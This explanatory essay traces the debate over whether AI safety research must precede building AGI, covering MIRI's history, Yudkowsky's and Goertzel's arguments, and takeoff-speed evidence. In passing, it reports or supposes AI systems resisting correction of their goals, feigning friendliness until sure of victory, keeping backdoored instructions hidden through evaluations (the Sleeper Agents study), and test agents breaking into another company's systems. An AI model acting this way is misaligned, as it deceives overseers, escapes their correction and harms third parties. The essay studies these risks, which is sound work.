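# Should AI safety research come before building AI, or should it aim to influence the first builders?

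## What the two positions say and how the dispute began

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) includes two kinds of work that can conflict. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, such as write better code, plan further ahead or learn from less data. Safety research tries to ensure that those systems do what people want and cause no serious harm. Since about 2000, some people have worried less about present systems than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every domain. To them, which work comes first matters a great deal because people might not get a second chance if the AGI they build is badly made.

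On the safety-first view, researchers must work out how to make advanced AI safe before anyone builds it. On the first-builder view, nobody can make the whole world wait for that, so the practical goal is for whoever builds advanced AI first to make it safe. Much of the early argument took place around one small organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Three people founded it in 2000, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. One of the founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the goal of safe advanced AI its early name, Friendly AI.

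*What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) limited the term to systems that can at least pursue goals by planning what to do in the real world, which excludes a spam filter. The term described outward behaviour, not any particular mechanism inside the machine. He gave little weight to the objection that nobody can define "friendly". As long as 95% of people agree that an AI wiping out the species would be bad, he argued, the programmers have at least one definite target. He ruled out designs that work only because the AI is still weak or holds false beliefs, since he expected AIs to pass the human level quickly and keep improving. Most researchers now call this work alignment, a word that MIRI dates to more than a decade later.

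### Four claims that people run together

"Friendliness first" can mean at least four things:

- Nobody may build AI of any kind until someone has solved friendliness.
- Nobody may build AGI until someone has solved friendliness.
- Safety research should outpace capabilities research.
- Whoever builds AGI first should make it friendly.

These differ greatly in what they would require. A ban on all AI would have ended work on machine translation and speech recognition, which a ban on AGI would allow. The claim about pace forbids nothing. It concerns where money and talent should go, and a donor could act on it with a single grant. The claim about the first builder sets a condition on the result but not on the order of the work, so a company could meet it by working on safety and capability together and finishing both at the same time.

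It is hard to find anyone prominent who supported a blanket ban on AI development until alignment is solved. The closest early example is Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who argued in 2000 for "relinquishment", or giving up certain dangerous technologies. But he set no condition for resuming work, so he was not asking AI researchers to wait for a solution. The closest recent example is MIRI's About page, where, as of November 2025, MIRI calls on the world to "stop AI development altogether" until there is a solution to alignment. Taken alone, that sentence describes a blanket ban, but the sentences around it concern superintelligence. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive asked for a narrower measure, an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding has drastically changed. MIRI's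 leaders add there that they would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. On the About page, MIRI probably meant a ban on only the most advanced systems and worded it loosely. Yudkowsky's definition supports this reading, since a problem that arises only with systems that make real-world plans is no reason to delay other systems.

MIRI now wants governments to ban everyone from building AGI. Yudkowsky had earlier adopted the ban as a rule for a builder, who should not proceed without positive knowledge that it is safe to do so. In a comment under his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg, an AGI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, summarized the position as first working out an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this strategy was risky. He wrote that people who try to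 solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than the first AGI, so anyone who follows this order is unlikely to be first. A researcher can adopt Yudkowsky's rule alone, though they may lose the race, while a government ban requires treaties and a way to detect violations.

The Singularity Institute argued for the claim about pace, holding that friendliness research should move faster than general-purpose AI research if the outcome is to be good. The idea comes partly from Yudkowsky, who in 2001 advised anyone who wants to change the relative speed of two technologies to accelerate the one they prefer. He called this selective support. Every extra supporter helps a little, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its backers have the political power to pass it. However, a field that moves twice as fast as another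 can still finish second if it starts far enough behind.

Nobody in the dispute has reason to reject the claim about the first builder if it is only a wish. It becomes a strategy once somebody adds a method, such as persuading the likely builders or becoming the builder oneself. A looser version, which didn't promise certainty, appealed to people already trying to build AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness, but they rejected the idea that the only alternatives were throttling AGI development and plunging recklessly into the unknown.

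A person can follow the ban on AGI as a personal rule and still hope to be the first to build it. The Singularity Institute started with neither position but came to hold roughly this combination.

### An institute for building AI quickly

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which set out how to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next, and continuing past the human level. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005.

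Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted an AI powerful enough to prevent catastrophe before nanotechnological war became possible. This was already an argument about the order of work, but it was mostly about building AI before nanotechnology, not about putting safety before AI. To move quickly, he planned for volunteers to develop an open-source AI architecture, a commercial industry to grow up around it by selling AI as a programmer's aid, and a nonprofit to pay for the final project. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and he thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

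Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. Two accounts of its original aim agree that it meant to build AI, but differ on whether the AI would need to be made friendly. MIRI's chief executive wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yet the chronology quotes the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as giving its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and "Friendly" would be redundant if intelligence guaranteed morality. The most likely explanation is timing, since an organisation fills in a tax return after the year it covers, and by April 2001 Yudkowsky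 had released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*.

Within weeks of the institute's founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of his plan obsolete because he now thought a private team could design a seed AI with far fewer resources. In a January 2001 mailing-list exchange, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he explained that he had stopped imagining that all of humanity would one day pool its computing power, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Another member of the list asked where she could find the development plan, the funding and the staff. That July the institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create the AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

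### The case for speed in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's book-length treatment of AI safety, published in June 2001, is the founding document on the problem. In its policy chapter, he concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after AI first becomes computationally feasible. He did not ask anyone to wait, which may surprise readers who know the later debate.

The argument is that more computing power lowers the intelligence researchers need to build an AI, because brute force can substitute for insight. It does not obviously lower the intelligence they need to make the AI Friendly, which he thought depended on architecture and depth of understanding. As computers improve, less and less able people can build an AI, eventually "any good hacker", while making it Friendly stays as hard as it was. Delay therefore widens the gap between the ability needed to build an AI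 and the ability needed to make it Friendly. The earliest possible builders would have to be brilliant, and those were the builders he trusted to get friendliness right.

Yudkowsky also predicted that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on everything else, so a careless rival would gain little by skipping it. The exception was if computing power became so plentiful that people could evolve AIs by trial and selection alone. Friendliness would then take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that cheated would win. He wrote that humanity might survive ten first-rank competitors under those conditions, but not a hundred. Today's large models seem closer to this exception, because developers train them with enormous amounts of computing power instead of designing them piece by piece.

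He opposed government action as firmly as MIRI now supports it. He expected legislators to choose whatever rules sounded most plausible, such as unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could objectively verify and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. He compared the attempt to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which those who understand the idea would do anyway and the others would only appear to do. He also rejected Joy's call for relinquishment, arguing that there is no "we" able to relinquish anything. As computing power grew, AI would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement, so a ban would give the lead to the people least likely to care about friendliness. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard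 (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the institute had made a basic mistake in failing to see how much the political process matters in creating safe AI.

With laws and bans set aside, Yudkowsky was left with selective support, which for the institute meant running its own Friendly AI project and trying to "evangelize" other projects. That spring, the Singularity Institute had announced on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that it had obtained tax-exempt status, that it was beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects, and that its long-term purpose was to build the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. In 2001, the organisation that people now associate with "safety first" was therefore pursuing both versions of the first-builder strategy.

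### Late 2002

By Yudkowsky's own account, his estimate of himself changed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and asking what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that flattered his importance. He also rejected the excuse that he had never had working code, because he had fully intended to write it.

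He had already written a book about the friendliness problem by then, though summaries of MIRI's history can make this unclear. But he says he had treated failure as a theoretical possibility, much as a teenager who knows about car accidents may still not wear a seat belt. He had even argued that a project could reasonably accept the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. In 2002 he decided that this reasoning undermined itself, because someone who does not know the rules of a game cannot know the penalty for being ignorant of them, and so cannot judge what risk is worth taking. He thought the only safe policy for such a person was to say "I'm not ready" and not move.

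In the essay he also answers the argument from competition. AGI researchers told him that if he delayed for the sake of safety, people who cared nothing about friendliness would build AGI first, an argument he used to make himself. He replied that even the best project can build something that kills everyone, and that the existence of worse projects does not make its design any safer.

This advice to a builder is hard to fault, but it doesn't address what happens if a careful project waits and a careless one finishes, which was Legg's objection. Another reader replied to Legg that there is no point in finishing sooner without something better to deliver. Both were right, because they were addressing different problems. Whether builders should switch on their own AI depends on whether it is safe, but affecting a stranger's AI requires influence, which Yudkowsky's resolution to wait did not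 give him.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a memoir about six years after the event, and its dates are imprecise. MIRI places his change of direction between 2000 and 2003. A commenter found a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to pursue human intelligence enhancement, and offered his ideas to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year to spend. He added that nobody was paying enough attention to support such work, and that Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, "goes on ticking". The commenter could not tell whether he wrote the message before or after his change of mind. Either way, he was considering alternatives to AI, and stayed with AI at least partly because nobody would fund them.

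### The people the institute was talking to

Few researchers in the early 2000s said openly that they meant to build AGI. Those who did formed a loose group that met on mailing lists and at the occasional conference. Several ran small companies, and some had raised venture capital by promising returns within five years. They were often on friendly terms with the institute. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the company Webmind, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

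Yudkowsky complained that this group gave status to people with working code or, failing that, to people ready to write it as soon as the money arrived. He wrote that anyone who admitted to not being ready lost standing at once. In his account, the group had no recognised place for someone who intended to build an AGI, could not yet do so, and was trying to find out what was missing. He had lost standing this way himself and was hardly a neutral witness. Some outsiders agreed with his colleagues. One commenter compared his programme to a plan to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it quietly for a lifetime.

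The institute did not itself follow the rule of waiting. In 2007 it changed its stated purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and fostering a research community, and made Goertzel its director of research. Yudkowsky published his case for saying "stop" in 2008. That same year, according to Timelines, a grant from his institute helped to found OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and eleven interns worked on it over the summer with money from Google. The institute later gave OpenCog less emphasis, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Its statement of purpose that year included developing the theory of safe self-improving AI. The 2013 version began with research, raising awareness and advising others, but kept a final clause under which the institute would, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself.

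## Why friendliness research was said to come first

The Singularity Institute changed its mind several times about building an AI itself, but its reasons for putting safety research first changed less. Yudkowsky (2006) gave a full early version of these reasons in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. He wrote that people need to solve the problem of Friendly AI before AGI exists, and added that he shouldn't even have to point this out.

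The conclusion is less obvious than that, because it rests on five separate claims:

1. A capable AI will not have good goals unless somebody gives it good goals.
2. Human values are so complicated that an AI with nearly the right ones could still be disastrous.
3. An AI might improve too fast for anyone to correct its mistakes.
4. Nobody can add safety to a finished design.
5. Safety research takes longer than capabilities research, and more of it has to happen in sequence.

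Several critics accept some of these and reject others, so it helps to take them one at a time.

### Capability and goals

The institute's founders had once assumed that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. By 2006 Yudkowsky thought such assumptions came from treating every mind as a human mind. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because all humans have much the same brain. Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy one tiny dot, and wrote that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He compared the mistake to old science fiction magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off women in torn dresses, because the artists had assumed without question that a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

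He called a related error the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the superintelligence may not want to make any. People make the same error when they argue that nobody should build AI because it could wipe out humanity, or that somebody should because it could cure diseases, without considering what the AI would be trying to do.

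Some people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, since a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any restriction. He answered that the ability to change one's goals is not a reason to change them. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. His argument is reassuring only if the AI starts out with good goals. MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, applies the same reasoning to an AI with bad goals. Such an AI would resist correction, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goal if its developers replaced that goal.

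Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and the institute's former director of research, was not convinced that intelligence and goals are so separate. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued over an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and by that definition such an AI could be highly intelligent. But he felt that its goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that the goal is stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals, and that he didn't know what harmony with the cosmos was supposed to mean.

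Muehlhauser made the stronger case in this exchange, but he established only that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible. How likely such a system is depends on how people build AI, and they don't pick designs at random from all possible minds. A company that trains its system on human writing and rewards it for being helpful probably starts with something much closer to a human mind than a random design would be. The argument for putting safety first can still hold, because it requires only the modest claim that intelligence does not automatically bring good goals, so somebody has to work out how to put them in.

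### Why a near miss might be a disaster

Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who criticised the institute for neglecting politics, had proposed in 2001 that designers make intelligent machines love people. The machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result, so that human happiness rewarded the machine and unhappiness punished it. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence using a system that had learned to recognise smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, if those counted as smiles.

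He explained the failure with a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. They had held back another 100 photographs for testing, and the network classified all of those correctly too. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing didn't reveal the error because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs.

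An AI that pursues smiles could pass its tests for a similar reason. While it is weaker than its programmers, it can get smiles only by doing things that people like. Once it is powerful enough, it can manufacture smiles directly, and the programmers find out too late that they taught it the wrong thing. Even if a superintelligence knew what the programmers meant, that would make no difference unless something in the AI led it to act on their intentions. Yudkowsky argued that "the code *is* the AI", rather than a set of instructions for the AI to read and query.

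Hibbard replied that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, the method in which a system learns from rewards. He also pointed to his newer design, from 2004, in which people's expressions of agreement train the machine's idea of happiness. This improves on counting smiles, but a powerful enough system could presumably produce expressions of agreement too, so the newer design may have the same problem.

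Programmers could also regret getting exactly what they asked for. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who build an AI to put their favourite political system into practice, believing that the system will make people happy. If they program in the system but not the goal of making people happy, the AI has no reason to stop when the system makes people miserable. He called this a philosophical failure, as opposed to a technical failure, in which code does something its programmers did not expect.

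Slightly wrong goals do not always lead to catastrophe. People already live with institutions that only roughly pursue what anyone wants, such as companies that maximise profit, and can regulate or close them. An AI with slightly wrong goals is a disaster if nobody can regulate it or shut it down, so the second premise depends heavily on the third.

### How fast an AI might improve

The idea behind Yudkowsky's seed AI goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve itself would soon far surpass human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from this "intelligence explosion". A hard takeoff is an explosion in which AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman before people can correct anything.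 In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed advantages that could make a hard takeoff possible. An AI could run on more hardware, copy itself and edit its own code, none of which a human brain can do.

Yudkowsky's main analogy was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942. The workers stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produced. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and sustains itself if *k* is 1 or more. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57, and it did. The builders had added material slowly and steadily, but the reaction became self-sustaining at one particular layer.

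A tiny difference in the quality of an AI could make an enormous difference to how far it improves. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the series eventually stops, after about 1,667 improvements in all (1 / (1 − 0.9994)). If each leads on average to 1.0006, the series can continue without limit.

But a hard takeoff requires fast growth as well as crossing the threshold, and the arithmetic does not show that growth would be fast. At 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round takes about 1,156 rounds to double. That is 19 hours if a round takes a minute, but more than three years if each round requires a day of experiments. Neutrons multiply quickly because each step takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas AI researchers may have to wait for training runs, new chips or results from the physical world.

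Because a hard takeoff was possible, Yudkowsky set stricter requirements for safety techniques. He ruled out any method that relies on programmers monitoring or rewriting the AI against its will, or controlling a reward button that a smarter AI could seize. He saw an AI that does not want to hurt anyone as the essential protection. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he also assumed them as a precaution, and he said that a plan should not leave people worse off if no jump comes. Assuming a jump is good practice for someone designing an AI. It is a weaker reason for delaying AI, because delay has drawbacks too and an assumption chosen for caution is not evidence about what will happen.

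Many people who take AI risk seriously disagree with Yudkowsky here. In a 2016 reply on the economics website Econlib, one writer agrees with him that an AI could pretend to be friendly until it was almost certain of victory, but disagrees that AI would gain capability very rapidly. On that point, he thinks the economist Robin Hanson won his long debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson doubts that one unnoticed machine in a basement could overtake the rest of the world within a month, because progress usually comes from many people and organisations at once. Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The announcement, *New report*, describes the 40,000-word work as taking "some initial steps" toward an answer.

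### Why safety might not fit a finished design

Yudkowsky thought engineers would fail if they built the AI first, left it switched off and then tried to make it safe, because Friendly AI is not a module that they can invent when they need it and "bolt on" to a finished design.

His reason was that the techniques AI researchers were using were unsuitable for Friendly AI. Users of neural networks cannot tell how the networks reach decisions, and the people who spent decades improving them had not been thinking about safety. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by trial and selection, usually produces code that does what the programmer asked, but the code may also do something else. Friendly AI as he conceived it had to keep exactly the same goal while rewriting itself many times, and neither technique could guarantee that. He compared the problem to the Y2K bug, which was expensive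 to fix because earlier programmers had not planned for dates after 1999. His nightmare was a world with powerful, public AI techniques that nobody could make safe without redoing thirty years of research.

Developers have since mostly done what he warned against. They train a very large neural network to predict text, which takes most of the computing power, and then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This works well enough for hundreds of millions of people to use the result, so the strong claim that nothing useful can be added at the end is false. MIRI replies that the later training changes a system's surface behaviour without deeply instilling the goals its developers want. MIRI could still be right, because training added at the end might be good enough for a chatbot but fail in a system that can plan around it, and success with the chatbot does not show whether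 it will.

### The timing argument

The argument needs the fifth premise to reach a conclusion about what to do now, because if safety research were quick, people could leave it until shortly before AGI arrived. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an assessment of the Singularity Institute's strategy, concludes that AGI development without a friendliness requirement will probably beat a provably friendly design. This is plausible, because the second project has to do everything the first does and also prove that its design is friendly. But it does not show that the safety work alone takes longer than the rest.

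The argument for doing friendliness research first is that theory builds on itself. When one theorem depends on another, mathematicians have to prove them in order, however many people are working on the problem. A company, by contrast, can often make AI more capable by buying more computers and running more experiments in parallel. Yudkowsky wrote that it takes years to lay firm foundations for Friendly AI. The argument is persuasive if safety depends mainly on a deep mathematical theory, but weaker if it depends mainly on testing many systems for many faults, since separate teams can divide much of that work, as in ordinary engineering.

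People who accept the premise usually recommend differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes this as reducing the development of dangerous technologies and accelerating that of technologies that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser and Salamon broadened the term to "differential intellectual progress", which covers ideas as well as machines. Like the institute, they recommended that work on AI safety outpace work on AI capability.

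Yudkowsky used the same kind of reasoning to decide whether Friendly AI or nanotechnology should come first. He asked whether each would help people deal with the other. He thought Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology, whereas the computing power from nanotechnology would only make careless AI easier to build, so he still wanted Friendly AI to come first. By that test, safety research should also come before capabilities research, unless capabilities research teaches people things they need for safety.

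Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is 20 years away and safety research at its present size needs 25 years. Fifteen of those years are steps that researchers must take one after another, and the other 10 are work that more people could share. If nothing changes, AGI arrives five years before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Doubling the safety staff cuts the 10 years of shareable work to 5, so safety is ready in year 15 + 5 = 20. If capabilities work slows by a fifth, each year brings 0.8 of a year's progress, so AGI arrives in year 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25.

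| What people do | Safety ready | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 25 | Year 20 |
| Double the safety staff | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| Slow capabilities work by a fifth | Year 25 | Year 25 |
| Both | Year 20 | Year 25 |

Either measure alone would have safety research finish just as AGI arrives, with no room for error, while both together would have it finish five years earlier. More money cannot shorten the sequential work, however. If AGI were 12 years away, even an unlimited safety staff would finish three years late, and only slower capabilities work could close the gap.

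The example makes safety look more manageable than it may be. It assumes that people know how much work remains, but nobody has made a superintelligence safe before, so nobody knows how long it takes. It also assumes that new researchers are as productive as the existing ones. If they were half as productive, safety would be ready after 21 years and 8 months, which is 20 months too late. The example also requires the slowdown to start at once and apply to every serious developer. If it began in year 10, AGI would arrive halfway through year 22 instead of in year 25.

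It also treats the two kinds of research as independent, which is probably the largest simplification. Safety researchers sometimes discover ways to make AI more capable, which would make AGI arrive sooner. They may also need advanced systems to study, as the AGI researcher Pei Wang argued, in which case slowing capabilities work would slow safety work too.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel announced some progress on his AGI project, OpenCog, and readers under the institute's influence filled the comments with hopes that it would fail. One compared going ahead without certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered in a post that is on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He called the view he was arguing against the "Scary Idea" and defined it as the belief that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for provably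 safe AGI is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race.

He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for this belief, so he built one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might quickly lose all respect for them.
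- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything except a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He granted that the conclusion follows from these premises, and found the first reasonably plausible. He doubted the second because human values have changed throughout history and still survive in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong view on the fourth, since the odds would depend on features of AGI that nobody had yet identified.

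Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A proof about a real machine depends on physics, which scientists keep revising, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He suspected that any AGI able to run on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

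Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would then develop a theory from what they observed, and humanity would decide what to do next. One option he listed was to pause AGI development because of the risks, so he accepted that people might one day have good reason to stop. But he objected to stopping before anyone had a system to learn from, because advanced AGI could cure diseases and many people die while they wait for it. He answered the Holocaust comparison with a half-joking one of his own, that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative fears amounts to killing his grandmother.

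Readers who sided with the institute replied that, on fragile values, he had answered a different claim. People can change their values over centuries and remain people, but this does not help a programmer who writes down a rough version of those values and leaves something out. They compared an untested AGI with untested software, which almost always has bugs, and asked why the part that keeps it from harming people would be an exception. Some thought even a 1% chance of extinction would justify serious research.

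The comparison with software is a strong argument against anyone who expects AI to be safe by default, but Goertzel didn't expect that. He wanted to find the bugs by testing, as programmers do with everything else. The reply about a 1% chance justifies paying people to study safety, which he supported, but does not come close to showing that he should stop building. Goertzel was right that the institute had shown more clearly that a catastrophe was possible than that it was likely.

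He partly admitted a weakness in his plan. He feared that some "nasty people" might take early-stage AGIs and hastily create a superhuman one that does bad things of its own accord. He called this different from the Scary Idea, but the outcome is the same, and publishing early AGI designs would make such misuse easier. His plan also works only if early systems are weak enough to study safely and similar enough to later ones to be informative.

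### How the premises look in 2026

The smiley-face scenario is outdated in one respect. An AI that learns about people only from pictures of their faces could easily confuse happiness with smiling. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, and a good model can explain why people would not want a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces. Models can also follow loosely worded requests and pick up unstated expectations, which Yudkowsky's generation expected to be very hard. If the second premise says that no one can convey complicated human norms to a machine, current models are strong evidence against it.

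MIRI grants that an AI may answer an ethics test the way its developers want, but says this does not mean the AI has human values. It distinguishes outer alignment, which is picking the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental because developers can reward behaviour but have no reliable way to check which goal produced it. Its main example is evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people could invent junk food.

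MIRI also cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and it kept them secret during evaluations, although it reasoned badly about when to lie. The experiment shows that a hidden aim can survive safety tests, but it isn't evidence that such aims often arise by themselves, because the researchers put this one there. Models do sometimes ignore limits that they could probably describe, as when agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Developers have made much more progress in getting models to know human norms than in getting them to act on those norms reliably.

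The evidence on takeoff speed is harder to interpret. MIRI points to the board game Go, where AI passed through the range of human professional skill within a year, going from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times without waiting for anything in the outside world, which isn't possible in most of science and business.

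The more direct question is whether AI is speeding up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that, if AI automates this research, the feedback could significantly accelerate progress, even though each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. These diminishing returns are the main obstacle. In March 2025, when the paper was written, AI systems already helped with code and training data but struggled with longer and vaguer tasks. That description was soon out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising.

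This is a big change in six months, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% figure also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and progress only slightly faster if its researchers were mostly waiting for computing power. An intelligence explosion would require each gain in capability to produce the next gain sooner, which this figure can't show.

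So far, Goertzel looks more right than Yudkowsky about the approach to AGI, which people have watched through years of successive models. This does not settle what happens after AGI arrives. Goertzel himself expected any hard takeoff to come only after AI had reached a high human level. Similarly, Fermi's team stacked the layers of its pile steadily, but the pile could not sustain a chain reaction until layer 57.

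Faster research would also change the timing example. Suppose AI doubles the pace of capabilities research from year 10, so that AGI arrives in year 15. If AI also doubles the pace of safety research, including the steps that must be done in sequence, the doubled safety staff finishes in year 15 too, which is still a tie. Safety falls behind if AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. That seems a real danger, because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, and it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a system has good goals.

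### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument depends on the modest form of the first premise, because if intelligence reliably brought good goals with it, there would be no safety problem to solve first. The argument does not depend on the claim about random minds, which Goertzel found the most plausible part of his reconstruction. The demand for mathematical proof is also unnecessary, since a developer might have very good reasons to trust a system without one.

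The complexity of human values has become less important. If developers cannot reliably install any goal, a simple goal is as much of a problem as a complicated one. If they learn to do so, an AI that understands what people want could perhaps take that as its goal, and much of the difficulty Yudkowsky described would disappear.

The argument also works without a hard takeoff, but only if something else makes mistakes permanent. An AI that hides its aims for ten years while people hand it more and more control could be as hard to correct as one that becomes superintelligent in a week. In the reply on Econlib, the writer accepts that an AI could deceive people but rejects a fast takeoff. If people can correct mistakes throughout, the case for finishing safety research first fails, and Goertzel's plan to build, study and adjust is better.

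Building a system has to wait for safety research only if nobody can add safety later. If developers can make a finished system safe before they let it act, they need to solve safety before switching it on, but not before building it. The claim about time is the reason to hurry. Without it, safety might still have to come before AGI, but researchers could leave most of the work until AGI was close.

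## Whether friendliness can be worked out before AI exists

The timing argument assumes that people can do safety research early if they have funding. Some AGI researchers denied this, arguing that nobody can make a machine safe without understanding how it works, and that nobody will understand how an AGI works until there is at least an early version to study. If they were right, a ban on building AGI until friendliness is solved would be permanent, because nobody could build the early version needed to solve it.

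How much the objection matters depends on what people cannot do in advance. If all safety research before AGI is useless, donors who pay for it are wasting their money. If early research helps but nobody can complete it without an AGI to study, donors should still pay for it.

*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* is a written debate on this question between Muehlhauser and Pei Wang, held over two weeks in April 2012. Wang was an AGI researcher at Temple University and chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. He agreed that, depending on what "AGI" meant, it could threaten humanity's existence and a good result would take careful effort. But he thought it was wrong to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research.

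### Raising an AGI

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system like this starts with the goals its designers gave it, but derives new ones from what it comes to believe. For example, a household robot given the goal of keeping the floor clean might notice that visitors bring in mud and adopt the goal of keeping them out. Wang argued that derived goals need not follow logically from the original ones and may come to dominate them. He didn't think this was always bad, since people's humanity doesn't follow logically from their biology either.

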